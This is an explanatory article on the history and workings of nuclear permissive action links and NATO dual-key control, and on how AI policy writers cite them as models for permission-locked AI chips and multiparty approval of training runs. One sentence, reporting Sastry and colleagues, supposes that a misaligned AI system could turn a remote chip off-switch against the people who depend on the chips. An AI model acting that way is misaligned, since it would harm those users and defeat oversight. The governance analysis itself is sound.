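# Permissive action links and NATO dual-key control as models for locks on AI chips

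## What the nuclear locks and dual keys were, and why AI policy cites them

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock, built into or attached to a nuclear weapon, that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. The United States began to fit PALs in 1962, when it already kept many nuclear weapons in Europe with its partners in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). Some weapons in Europe were under dual-key control, in which the United States and the host ally (the NATO state where the weapon was kept) each controlled part of the process, and both had to act before anyone could use the weapon. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) policy now cite both PALs and dual-key control as precedents for computer chips that would run only with permission, and for large computing facilities that would start certain work only when several parties agree.

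The locks and keys were meant to let the United States keep nuclear warheads ready for war on allied soil without allowing the ally to use them by itself. The United States began stationing warheads in allied countries in the late 1950s, and in many cases the ally owned and crewed the aircraft or missile that would carry them. The United States kept custody, meaning legal and physical possession of the warhead. But a Soviet attack might reach an airfield within minutes, so NATO planners wanted the warheads close to the aircraft or already mounted, with crews on alert. Each of these measures left fewer barriers to an allied crew using an American warhead without permission.

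*Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), from the US Department of Defense (DoD), defines "use control" as the measures that allow authorized use of a weapon and "prevent or delay" unauthorized use. These measures combine weapon design, operating procedures, security and safety rules. A lock that a skilled thief could eventually open can still be worth having, because holding for some hours gives soldiers time to recover the stolen weapon.

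### Lock, two-person rule, dual key and order

The coded lock, the two-person rule, the dual key and the order to use the weapon work quite differently, but accounts of nuclear control often conflate them.

According to DoD, entering the correct code into a PAL enables the weapon's prearming circuitry, which must be active before the weapon can arm. The PAL checks only the code, not who enters it or under what circumstances, so a thief with the correct code would get the same result as a general.

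The two-person rule is a procedure that requires two people, usually from the same state, to be present or act together whenever anyone handles the weapon or its critical parts, so that each can see and stop a wrongful act by the other. Hardware sometimes reinforces the rule. In the control centres for American Minuteman missiles, for instance, two key switches are too far apart for one officer to turn both, though the two officers serve in the same air force and take orders from the same president.

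A dual-key arrangement requires officers from two governments to act together before a nuclear weapon can be used. On the Thor missiles that the United States supplied to Britain in the late 1950s, a British officer held one key and an American officer held the other. The arrangement guards against either government using the weapons without the other's agreement, which is a different danger from a single officer acting without authority.

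The authenticated order is a message directing a unit to use a weapon, with proof that the sender is entitled to give the order. It is separate from the enabling code, which only opens the lock. A bomber crew can take off with the PALs on its weapons already open and still have no authority to drop the weapons. A unit can also have a genuine order but lack the code, so it is authorized to fire a weapon that will not arm.

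Under NATO procedure, these controls overlap at a single base. The base might have a coded lock, pairs of guards, officers of two nationalities and a message centre, which are easy to mistake for one system. DoD describes two parallel chains of command. NATO commanders send authority for the mission to the allied unit that will deliver the weapon, while US commanders send authority for transfer and release to the American custodial unit that guards it. The custodial unit hands the weapon over only when a valid order has arrived through both chains. It then remains responsible for the weapon until it has an order authorizing release, although the transfer and release orders normally arrive together.

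The differences show most clearly when one asks whom each control would stop.

| Control | One disloyal officer | Host ally acting alone | Thief who carries the weapon off | United States acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL, with the code in American hands | Stops him, unless he has the code | Stops or delays it | Stops or delays him | No effect |
| Two-person rule among Americans | Stops him, unless his partner joins in | Little effect against an armed seizure | No effect after the theft | No effect |
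| Dual key | Stops him, unless the other state's officer joins in | Stops it, unless it seizes the second key | Depends on whether the keys act on the warhead or only on the launcher | Stops it, for that weapon |
| Authenticated order | No physical barrier | No physical barrier | No physical barrier | No effect |

Only the dual key restrains the United States, and only for the weapon it controls. An order specifies what people may do but cannot physically stop them, so the other controls exist in case someone disobeys.

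In the nuclear field, safety means protection against accidents such as fires, crashes, lightning and faulty components, while security means protection against people who deliberately misuse a weapon. In a 1961 accident, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of its arming sequence as it fell. Engineers can treat this kind of danger as a matter of probability, and the American design standard requires less than one chance in a million of a nuclear detonation in an accident. No comparable figure exists for a determined adversary, who will look for the weakest point. PALs are security devices, but the same hardware can also affect safety, so DoD requires designers to assess every use-control feature for its effect on safety.

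### AI chips and the case for controlling them

The AI proposals would place a lock on computing hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "AI chip" for the high-end chips that data centres buy for AI work, not the chips in a home computer or games console. Developers train an advanced AI model by linking thousands of these chips to run the long calculation in which the model learns from data. A chip lock is any mechanism in such a chip, or in its firmware (the low-level software that operates it), that blocks or limits computation unless permission has been given. In the paper's version, a small additional processor on the chip would hold a digital certificate with a cryptographic signature that outsiders cannot forge. A regulator would renew the certificate periodically, and the chip's producer could administer the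 scheme. If the certificate expired, the chip would slow down or stop.

Why put the lock there? AI development depends on data, algorithms and computing power, and the first two are easy to copy. Once someone has published an algorithm or leaked a trained model, no authority can call it back. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power differs in four respects:

- Authorities can detect it, because training at the largest scale takes thousands of chips in a big data centre that draws a great deal of electricity.
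- A seller or a government can exclude people from it, since a chip is a physical object that sits in one place.
- It can be counted, in chips or in the number of operations they perform.
- It comes from a very concentrated supply chain, in which a handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

The last of these points is the most relevant to locks, because a government that wanted a lock in every new AI chip would have to deal with only a few companies and could do so before the chips left the factory. The United States was in an even stronger position with its warheads, because it built, owned and guarded them itself.

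Sastry and colleagues also describe weaknesses in the case for locks on chips. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability, hardware becomes cheaper, and new training methods may let developers spread one training run over several smaller sites. Some specialized models with dangerous uses may never need much computing power. A lock on chips would therefore mainly affect the most advanced systems at any given time, and it would become less effective at restricting any particular ability. Sastry and colleagues also warn that criminals, or even a misaligned AI system, could use a remote off switch against the people who depend on the chips. They think such a mechanism is justified, if at all, only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

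### How the analogy entered AI policy

Jason Matheny was among the first to put the comparison into a phrase, when he called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". He was then the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which made recommendations to the US Congress (CSET, *AI War Games and the Challenge of China*). On the commission he worked on cooperation with allies, and he discussed its proposal for a multilateral working group on AI on the podcast Eye on AI (2020). The phrase doesn't specify whether the lock would sit on a weapon, a trained model or a chip, or whether a commander, a company or a foreign government would hold the code.

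The commission itself applied the comparison to weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, NSCAI asked the government to fund research on features that would keep unauthorized users from operating or reprogramming autonomous weapons. It added that the United States might share suitable methods with Russia and China. The chapter mentions PALs only in an endnote, as a precedent for such sharing, and the chapter summary on NSCAI's website omits the endnote. The commission dated the sharing of PAL technology with the Soviet Union to the 1970s, but other accounts place it in the early 1960s.

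The endnote uses the precedent more cautiously than later citations might suggest. The commission doubted that AI had any equivalent of the PAL, which would have to lower the risk of "unauthorized or accidental escalation" without greatly improving the system's military performance. A PAL easily meets that condition because it adds nothing to a weapon's range or explosive power. Many improvements to military AI would fail it, including better target recognition, which the commission says could reduce mistaken attacks. It would also make a weapon more effective, so a state that gave it to a rival would be arming the rival. A chip lock arguably meets the condition better than most of the technologies the commission was considering, because it can only withhold computation. The commission's wording also covers more than a PAL provides. Accidental escalation by an AI system is a safety problem,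 and a lock that checks permission would not prevent an authorized system from malfunctioning.

Three years later, Sastry and colleagues applied the comparison to chips. They describe a proposal, which they call speculative, under which a very large training run could begin only after several parties had each approved it with a digital signature. In support, they cite PALs, which "require multiple authorized individuals in order to unlock nuclear weapons".

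One officer who knows the whole code can open a permissive action link. DoD's definition mentions coded inputs but not the number of people who supply them. Several people are needed only if a procedure forbids anyone to work on the weapon alone or if the code is divided. Both arrangements were used, which probably explains the mistaken belief that the lock itself requires several people. Some early mechanical locks had four digits so that two people could each know half the combination. But a person who knows two of the digits has only 100 combinations left to try, compared with 10,000 for someone who knows none. The multisignature protocols that Sastry and colleagues propose for chips do not have this weakness, because a missing signature remains just as hard to forge however many of the others an attacker has collected.

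The mistake matters because it attaches the precedent to the wrong proposal. A PAL is much more like the renewable certificate described above than like joint approval of a training run. In both cases, one authority decides alone whether to issue permission, and the device checks only whether that permission is valid. The United States could unlock a PAL in Europe without an ally's agreement, just as a regulator with sole power over chip licences could grant or refuse them without anyone else's agreement.

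Joint approval is meant to stop any one party from acting alone. Sastry and colleagues suggest government regulators, independent auditors or an international body as possible holders of control rights, and these parties might well disagree. The two-person rule offers little guidance here because it divides a task between people who serve the same government. The dual key is a closer precedent for shared control between states, since two governments each held something needed for a launch and either could stop it by refusing.

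The Thor arrangement is also a precedent for the difficulties of shared control. Sastry and colleagues concede that a rule against acting alone gives every participant a veto, and that a veto over valuable technology is itself a form of concentrated power. Thor had only two participants, who were allied against a common enemy and hoped never to fire the weapon. An AI developer, by contrast, very much wants to start its training run, perhaps for commercial reasons that the other parties do not share, and each additional signatory could refuse or ask for something in return.

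## How weak custody in Europe led to the decision to install coded locks

Until 1962 the United States relied mainly on custody to keep its allies from using American warheads on their own. The Atomic Energy Act prohibited foreign governments from possessing American atomic weapons, but it did not mention custody. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles appears to have introduced the term in December 1957, when he offered NATO warheads "under U.S. custody". SHAPE, the alliance's military headquarters in Europe, defined custody as enough American control over access to a weapon that anyone taking it without authorization would have to use force. The Defense Department's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) notes that SHAPE did not specify how much force.

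### Custody on alert

In 1958 Defense Department officials assured Congress that the nuclear parts of the weapons would stay apart from the aircraft and missiles meant to carry them. Under that arrangement, an allied pilot who took off without permission would have had no working bomb. In January 1960 General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, ended the separation for part of his force by putting the alliance's atomic strike units on Quick Reaction Alert, with complete weapons aboard allied planes and missiles. The new procedures took effect in July. A typical allied squadron kept four aircraft on this alert.

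In April 1962 a team from the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that developed and produced American warheads, toured ten NATO sites to check their security. A State Department observer who travelled with them described the arrangements in *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962). The United States had supplied Jupiter missiles to Italy and Turkey, and at each launch position three typically stood upright with their warheads attached, ready to launch within fifteen minutes. Soldiers of the host country ran the gate, checked credentials and guarded each missile. One American air policeman usually walked the enclosure to keep the warheads in view, while an American officer in the launch van wore the keys the crew needed to fuel and fire the missiles.

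The observer called American custody of the Jupiter warheads "essentially symbolic". The Americans could not reach the warheads unless the host country's crew lowered the missiles for them. Flying all the warheads out would have taken forty-five hours, if enough cargo aircraft came from elsewhere in Europe.

At the air bases, the allied unit supplied all the guards. The American custodians kept track of the weapons and carried pistols only to protect themselves. The observer concluded that allied forces could easily take the mounted weapons whenever they felt the need, and that the United States had no effective plan to stop them.

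The Defense Department argued that the agreement with the host government, together with an American's control of the final launch step, legally amounted to full American possession of a missile's warhead. The department also thought it impractical to store a vital part of the warhead separately, because refitting the part would delay a launch too long and might make the system less safe. The Pentagon's atomic energy office said American custody of these missiles "hung by the thin thread" of one key.

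### What the congressional inspectors saw

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC and the military's nuclear work, had objected to these arrangements before its members saw them. Ramey writes in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the committee discussed custody in a closed session on 2 February 1960, and a New York newspaper carried an evidently well-informed story the next morning. President Eisenhower then had to discuss sharing nuclear weapons at a press conference. That afternoon the committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, issued a statement recalling that officials had repeatedly promised to keep the weapons in American custody.

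In November and December 1960, Representative Chet Holifield led a subcommittee to fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. An Atomic Energy Commission commissioner went with them, as did Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who advised the committee. Agnew later recalled seeing four German F-84F fighter-bombers at the end of a runway, each carrying two atomic bombs. By his account, the only sign of American control was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine, who said he would shoot the pilot if the planes tried to take off, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

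This account is one man's memory of one airfield, but it fits the 1962 survey. The survey found the same division of labour between allied guards and a few American custodians, after the Pentagon had been given more than a year to respond to the committee's complaints.

In a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), Holifield told General Lyman Lemnitzer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that some host governments seemed unstable or open to Communist infiltration. He feared that someone might seize the weapons in "a Colonel's Revolt". Agnew had suggested putting an electronic device on each weapon, with Americans holding the master control. The committee's members took the idea to the AEC when they came home, and the laboratories started work on it.

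In a memorandum of January 1961, the month John F. Kennedy became president, the laboratories proposed putting a receiver inside the weapon that would block arming until it received a coded signal. Lawyers and officials had been arguing over whether a sentry and a key counted as possession. The proposal gave them a way to strengthen American control without taking the weapons off alert.

The subcommittee sent its report to the new administration early in 1961. The report accused the State and Defense Departments of not complying with the intent of the Atomic Energy Act and of making secret arrangements with allies that Congress had never reviewed. If the government wanted to share possession of the weapons, the subcommittee wrote, it should ask Congress to change the law. The subcommittee also called for locks. The Pentagon's atomic energy office thought the report might have been the "decisive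 blow" in the military's loss of control over nuclear weapons, although the military had only recently won custody of them from the AEC.

Kennedy first restricted deployments. On 20 May 1961 he approved the pending plan for distributing nuclear weapons to military commands, on condition that no additional weapons went to support allied forces. The National Security Archive, a private research organization, says the halt lasted until plans to install the locks were under way. Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric argued in March 1962 that withholding weapons from allied units the United States had promised to support would badly damage the alliance. In a directive the next month, Kennedy allowed deployments for allied forces to resume and told the AEC to develop and produce permissive action links as soon as practicable.

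### The objections of the Joint Chiefs

The Joint Chiefs accepted the locks for weapons that foreign personnel might reach. Lemnitzer told Holifield's committee in September 1962 that the device served a useful purpose "in certain areas", and that the Chiefs understood the aim of preventing other nationals from misusing a weapon. They objected to rapidly extending the programme to weapons that only Americans handled. In their view, nobody else could get at those weapons, so locks would bring risks with little benefit.

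The main risk was that the code would not arrive. If a nuclear explosion destroyed the headquarters that held it, or cut communications with the front, American troops would have weapons that did not work. Lemnitzer said that "we can be disarmed in effect" by a device that engineers had rushed. The Chiefs saw this as one case of a general conflict between control and readiness.

The committee had supplied evidence for this fear when its members found that one base's link to Norstad's headquarters in Paris ran over commercial and local telephone lines. Holifield drew a different conclusion and had pressed for a separate American short-wave radio system. A coded lock would make good communications more urgent, but the weapons already needed them, because a unit without a working line could not receive an order to fire.

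Kennedy had already approved the locks three months before the hearing, so Lemnitzer was arguing about how many weapons would get them and how soon.

### The debate in the State Department

State Department officials argued about custody on legal and diplomatic grounds, but at first they had little direct knowledge of it. According to *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*, a National Security Archive text reprinted by OpEdNews, John Millar proposed inspecting the storage sites and was refused. His colleague Philip Farley then advised a senior official to use General Norstad's visit to Washington to persuade Norstad that the department needed to know how custody worked.

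The department had also defended the system in public and to Congress. In a joint memorandum of August 1961, State and Defense lawyers argued that the alert arrangements were legal, partly because Americans controlled access to the weapons and were responsible for guarding them. The observer on the April 1962 tour found that Americans did neither at the air force sites. He also recalled that the Justice Department had first described the Jupiter arrangement as "joint custody", whereas the United States had told the Soviet Union about two years earlier that its custody was exclusive. He thought "joint custody" was the accurate description.

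In the autumn of 1961, a task force under General Earle Partridge reported that safeguards on weapons under American control were adequate. It still recommended steps to keep anyone from seizing the weapons assigned to allied forces, and said that permissive links would help. According to the same text on OpEdNews, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Kennedy that the task force had not concentrated on the security of the weapons, and that the Defense Department should look into it further.

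A second issue was whether the United States could treat its allies differently from its own forces. Officials from the White House and both departments told Holifield's committee that American nuclear plans had to be uniform. They had already applied this principle that spring, when they decided not to put two-stage weapons (hydrogen bombs) on allied alert aircraft and also took them off American ones. Several members of the committee objected in a letter to Kennedy on 14 May 1962. Holifield believed that NATO had never promised equal treatment and that Congress had deliberately required a separate review of each agreement with an ally.

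### Wiesner's five alternatives

By early 1962 the laboratories were developing two different locks. After a visit, General Maxwell Taylor, then Kennedy's military adviser, compared them in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962). The Sandia laboratory had a simple combination lock, mainly for the Jupiters, that would be ready in the autumn. It would impose a delay of two to four hours on an intruder who knew how to take a warhead apart. The Livermore laboratory was designing a system that would also resist tampering, but it needed several years, and engineers could build it only into new weapons.

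Taylor was troubled that the scientists had set their own objectives. Nobody had told them which weapons to protect, how well the lock had to perform or who in the chain of command would hold the code.

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, took up some of these questions in a memorandum of 29 May 1962, which forms part of the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). He listed four possible purposes for a lock, each technically harder than the one before:

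1. to stop a mentally ill individual from using a weapon;
2. to satisfy the legal and political requirement of American control;
3. to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in battle;
4. to make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized it by force.

Existing safeguards at least partly met the first purpose. No available lock could fully achieve the fourth, which would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. Wiesner asked how useful the best available equipment would be and how quickly the government could install it, but he did not choose among the purposes.

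He expected the lock to give "probably decisive" protection against disturbed individuals and to deter military units from unauthorized use. He left the legal question aside as beyond his review. In response to concerns about readiness, he noted that a commander could keep the combination at any level. In an emergency, headquarters could give it to the American custodian beside the weapon, which would make the unit as ready as it had been without a lock but remove the added protection. The lock's value therefore depended on how the codes were handled, which he left open.

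Wiesner then set out five programmes, with the AEC's estimates of their costs and completion dates. Each programme after the first covered everything in the previous one and more.

| Alternative | Weapons covered | Installation complete | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey; bombs for allied aircraft normally on quick alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons for allied NATO forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
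| III | As II, with the British systems included | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| IV | As III, plus American weapons committed and sent to NATO, except those on American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| V | As IV, plus American weapons based in Britain and those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Alternative I would have put locks on the weapons that had most alarmed the inspectors, for about an eighth of the cost of Alternative V. Alternative III would have put locks on every weapon meant for an ally. Alternative V added $13.2 million to that, more than half its total cost, for locks on weapons that American forces would fire themselves.

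Kennedy chose Alternative V. In National Security Action Memorandum (NSAM) 160, dated 6 June 1962, he committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon that NATO commands held or would later receive, whether American or allied troops were to fire it. He asked the secretary of defense to prepare an installation schedule in consultation with the secretary of state, because the schedule might raise political problems. He also ordered urgent research on more advanced locks.

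The memorandum gives no reason for including American forces. Uniformity was probably a major reason, since locks on allied weapons alone would have made distrust of the allies obvious. Wiesner's third purpose was another, because an American unit under attack might also fire without orders. The inclusion of American weapons matters for the use of the PAL as a precedent because the United States asked its allies to accept a restriction that it was also placing on its own troops, although Americans would hold the codes in both cases.

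### The $23.3 million request

The plan needed a supplement to the AEC's budget, so it went back before the Joint Committee. The request for $23.3 million matched, apart from rounding, Wiesner's estimate for all of Alternative V. Congress would authorize the full sum at once, but the AEC expected to spend only $10.7 million of it in the fiscal year that ended in June 1963.

The committee that had first asked for the locks was now uneasy about the size of the order. Holifield told Lemnitzer that the government had gone "a little bit further than we had anticipated". He wanted locks used selectively, against saboteurs and spies at sites where foreigners surrounded the weapons. He thought they would cause needless obstruction or delay on American ships. The committee also feared a commitment to put locks on every weapon system before anyone had operational experience with the device.

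The record of the committee's original position is less clear. According to the Pentagon's atomic energy office, the recommendations of the 1960 inspection included a PAL on all weapons in NATO Europe, which would have included American ones. Perhaps that summary was too broad, or perhaps the committee narrowed its aims once it saw the cost. By September 1962, Holifield and Lemnitzer agreed that weapons held only by American forces should not be the first to get PALs.

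### Installation, from the Cuban crisis to 1981

The Joint Chiefs submitted a schedule on 11 August 1962 for installing the locks, starting that October. Lemnitzer (1962), in *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas*, also reported a study of communications from every nuclear site in Europe to headquarters, and unannounced tests with simulated release messages. After two of its technicians joined a survey of NATO weapons, Sandia developed and demonstrated another device in six weeks.

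The locks had not yet been installed when the Cuban missile crisis began. On 22 October 1962, as Kennedy prepared to announce a naval blockade of Cuba, he worried that the Soviet Union might retaliate against the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and that the missile crews might fire them. The Joint Chiefs ordered that no one fire the Jupiters in Turkey or Italy without Kennedy's specific authorization, even after an attack. If anyone tried, the American custodians were to destroy the weapons or make them inoperable.

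The orders amounted to the advice Agnew had given the sentry. According to the survey made six months earlier, the quickest ways to stop a launch were to puncture the missile with rifle fire, so that the fuel ran out, or to wreck the equipment in the launch van, for instance with a grenade. Neither would have prevented others from taking the warhead.

The crisis also increased the pressure for readiness. On 25 October the president issued NSAM 199, which cancelled part of an earlier order so that weapons could be loaded onto NATO alert aircraft, but the policy of installing locks continued. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme the government's highest priority.

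By the summer of 1964, the work had not gone entirely to plan. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, a collection of records on presidential control of nuclear weapons, lists a letter of 22 July 1964 from the deputy secretary of defense to the White House about the "modified installation" of PALs on various weapon systems. Wiesner's target for completing Alternative V was August 1964. His plan had also specified no hardware for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear missile that posed a special problem because it was so small and likely to be deployed so far forward.

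Ten years later, Greece and Turkey, NATO members that both had American nuclear weapons on their soil, came close to general war. In July 1974 the military government in Athens backed a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island. Either government might have wanted the weapons for use against the other, a different danger from that of a rogue colonel. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger learned during this period that some tactical nuclear weapons still had no PAL, and fitting them took about two more years.

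Accounts of the programme give completion dates more than a decade apart because they measure different things. The early dates refer to the crash programme of 1962, which aimed to put some kind of lock on the weapons then in Europe by August 1964. The mid-1970s date refers to the tactical weapons that the programme had missed or that entered service later. Counting the replacement of the simplest locks gives an even later date. Wiesner had accepted mechanical combination locks for certain bombs only as "an interim measure", until engineers could design something better that would fit. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

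## How a permissive action link works

The coded locks ranged from mechanical combination locks to electronic switches with twelve-digit codes. Most of the details are secret. *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2010), an order from the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's weapons work, restricts sensitive information about use control to people with a valid need to know. The public record therefore consists of official definitions, released documents with gaps, and outsiders' attempts to piece these together.

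*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) gives a detailed account from inside the laboratories. Stevens worked on weapon safety for decades, but he had no part in the first PALs and relied on documents and colleagues who had worked on them for that history.

### From the code to a weapon that can be armed

On the first missiles with coded switches, American custodians had to unlock the warhead on the ground, before anyone could launch it. The steps were roughly these:

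1. Higher headquarters releases the enabling code to the custodians. The order to use the weapon is a separate message.
2. Two custodians run a cable from a portable controller to the weapon.
3. They set the digits on the controller, which sends them into the weapon as a series of electrical pulses.
4. A switch inside the weapon responds only to the right series. It closes, and so completes an arming circuit that it had kept open.
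5. The weapon is now enabled, which means that the crew can arm it. It still needs the arming signals themselves and, on most types, physical signs that it is on its way to a target.

Stevens calls the pulses a code, "but not in a cryptographic sense". They only had to match the pattern set in the switch.

The early controllers and batteries that Sandia's engineers carried onto planes for briefings in Washington weighed about 25 pounds. Once the locks were in Europe, the batteries and chargers became unreliable, and Sandia sent two engineers to help the troops and report faults. Some officers felt that civilians had forced hardware on them that did not work, and Stevens recalls officers, some of them retired, accosting him about it. Their complaint was reasonable, because a custodian with a dead controller presumably could not open the lock even with the right code.

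### The successive locks

Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) sorts the locks into a mechanical type and five lettered categories, with no Category E. The Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) covers only the types then in use but names the weapons that carried them. The table combines these two lists with other open accounts.

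| Lock | Code | How custodians or crew enter it | After wrong codes | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three, four or five digits, depending on the account | By hand, at the weapon | No reported limit | Two people can each hold part of the combination |
| Category A | One code of four digits | Portable controller, on the ground | No reported limit | Electromechanical switch for missiles |
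| Category B | One code of four digits | On the ground or from the cockpit | Limited tries in later versions | Crew can check the code, relock the weapon or change the code |
| Category C | One code of six digits | Accounts give little detail | Limited tries | Possibly a late form of Category B |
| Category D | Several codes of six digits | Controller or cockpit | Limited tries | Group codes, training codes and codes that disable the weapon |
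| Category F | Several codes of twelve digits | Accounts give little detail | Limited tries | At least partly electronic; can disable the weapon |

The mechanical locks went on small or simple weapons. The State Department lists them on nuclear artillery shells, demolition charges that soldiers carried into position, and the Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles. Some locks interrupted a circuit, and others kept people from reaching the controls or inserting a part the weapon needed.

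Category B added a cockpit controller that let the crew enter the code to unlock a bomb in flight, and relock it if headquarters called them back. Without this controller, custodians had to unlock the bomb before take-off, and it stayed unlocked for the whole flight.

The most important change came with Category D, which introduced the multiple-code coded switch. According to the Department of State, each switch held six six-digit codes, any one of which would allow the crew to arm the weapon. With a single-code switch, headquarters could either give many weapons the same code, so that releasing one exposed the rest, or give each weapon its own code and transmit a long list in wartime. Multiple codes allowed weapons to be unlocked in groups. For example, if a bomb shared one code with every bomb at its base and another with every bomb in Europe, headquarters could unlock either group with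 one short message and leave all other weapons locked.

A training code produced a realistic response during an exercise while the weapon stayed locked, so crews could practise without learning a live code. Other codes disabled the weapon. Accounts disagree on whether codes could also set the size of the explosion and, if so, which category of code did so. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, confirms that most modern American PALs include a multiple-code switch, but it doesn't give the code categories or lengths.

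The sources also differ on dates and on the number of codes. Stevens writes that air force units received the first kits for their missiles in 1961. Sandia National Laboratories' *History of the Mk 49 Warhead*, which covers the Jupiter's warhead, says that the AEC requested the device in April 1962 and dates the retrofit to 29 September 1962. The later date is much more likely, since it fits the autumn delivery that General Taylor had been told to expect. But the Jupiters in Turkey still had no locks during the Cuban missile crisis, which began three weeks later, so the September date may mark the release of the kits rather than their installation at the launch sites.

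Nuclear Weapon Archive also describes every PAL as needing two different codes, entered at the same time or nearly so. This contradicts the State Department's list, in which Categories A and B have one code each and any one of Category D's six codes is enough.

### Guessing the code

Someone without the code can defeat a lock by finding the code or bypassing the lock. Suppose that a thief trying to guess the code needs ten seconds to enter each guess, and that a lock with limited tries allows five. Both figures are assumptions, because public accounts give neither.

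A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes, so a thief who spends 10 seconds on each would need about 28 hours to try them all. On average he would succeed in half that time. If the lock stops accepting codes after five failures, his chance of success is 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%, however long he keeps the weapon.

| Code length | Time to try every code | Chance of success in 28 hours, with no limit | Chance of success with five tries |
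|---|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 28 hours | 100% | 0.05% |
| Six digits | 116 days | 1% | 0.0005% |
| Twelve digits | About 317,000 years | 1 in 100 million | 5 in a trillion |

Limiting the tries therefore does more than adding two digits. Over 28 hours, a thief has a twentieth of the chance of opening a four-digit lock with a limit that he has of opening a six-digit lock without one, and the difference grows after that. A twelve-digit code with no limit would also be safe from this thief, but only because he enters codes so slowly. A machine that entered a thousand codes a second could run through every six-digit code in about 17 minutes, but it would not improve his chance against a lock that allows only five tries.

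The limit on tries also helps when part of the code has leaked. Without it, a custodian who holds half of a four-digit code could try the remaining 100 combinations in about 17 minutes. With five tries, his chance of success is 5%, which is still uncomfortable. Group codes make guessing easier, because a switch that accepts any of six codes gives each guess six chances to be right. The two additional digits in a Category D lock more than make up for this, and five tries would have about a 0.003% chance of success. These figures assume that the codes were chosen at random.

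A limit on tries lets anyone who can reach the weapon disable it by entering wrong codes on purpose, and a frightened custodian might do so by mistake. How serious this is depends on what happens after the last try, and accounts conflict. Nuclear Weapon Archive describes a lockout, which on later Category B locks lasts until someone resets the device. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, writes that the weapon permanently disables itself. Bellovin, a computer security researcher who has never held a security clearance, compiled his account from published books and released documents. Both descriptions may be right for different models. Other accounts of the newer locks say the disabled weapon goes back to the factory for rebuilding, which for a unit at war is effectively permanent.

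### Going around the lock

A lock may be easy to bypass even if nobody can guess its code. A skilled intruder could have bypassed the simple lock planned for the Jupiter missiles in only two to four hours. Guessing a four-digit code would have taken him far longer, so a longer code would not have delayed him any further.

Designers first protected the lock by placing the switch deep inside the weapon, where an intruder would have to take much of the weapon apart to reach it. Bellovin reports that some early locks also carried false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. This protection depended on controlling who had the manuals. In October 1961 the weapons laboratories issued a joint safety report, which Stevens helped finish, that recommended coded controls. According to the National Security Archive, he worried that the manuals and training courses for troops explained the weapons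 so thoroughly that they would help a disloyal soldier. He proposed leaving out unnecessary detail and giving the manuals to fewer people.

Hiding the switch and strengthening it are both weak defenses against an intruder who has carried the weapon away. He can work on it in private, with good tools and for as long as he likes, and he needs to find only one route that the designers overlooked. Even an indestructible lock would not help if he could bypass it through the parts around it. From 1961, scientists at Livermore therefore tried to make the weapon become useless as soon as anyone interfered with the lock. This is called a tamper response, and proposals for locks on AI chips use the same principle.

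Kennedy's order of June 1962 covered the locks for Europe and also made it official policy for the laboratories to develop mechanisms that would make a weapon destroy itself if anyone tried to bypass the link. The AEC moved the work from Livermore to Sandia in mid-1963, and by 1964 engineers had shown that the idea was practical. But Stevens records that by the end of 1965 the advanced designs were finished but had no customer, and the team had broken up. Designers later built the principle into weapons with Category D and F locks.

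The Department of Defense distinguishes two ways in which an American weapon can be made useless:

- With *command disablement*, a person decides to disable the weapon, for instance because its guards are about to be overrun. The system puts essential parts out of action without an explosion.
- With *active protection*, sensors detect an attempt to reach critical parts, and the system damages or destroys those parts automatically. Nobody has to be there.

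Not every weapon has command disablement or active protection. Command disablement works only if a guard is alive, loyal and quick enough to trigger it, and active protection needs sensors that can tell an intruder from a maintenance crew. Stevens defines command disablement as delaying a particular threat, which is a more modest claim than permanently destroying the weapon. An intruder with a disabled weapon still has its nuclear material, although he would need much more skill to use it.

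Sandia tested these protections by having some of its engineers attack what others had designed, a practice it called blackhatting. It also sent a prototype of the first coded switch to the National Security Agency, the government's codebreaking service. Specialists there tried for about two weeks to discover the code and failed. The switch was noisy, however, and people had already suspected that the sound might reveal the code. John Kane, an engineer in the division that had developed the switch, was not satisfied and, after some experiments, found a way to pick it.

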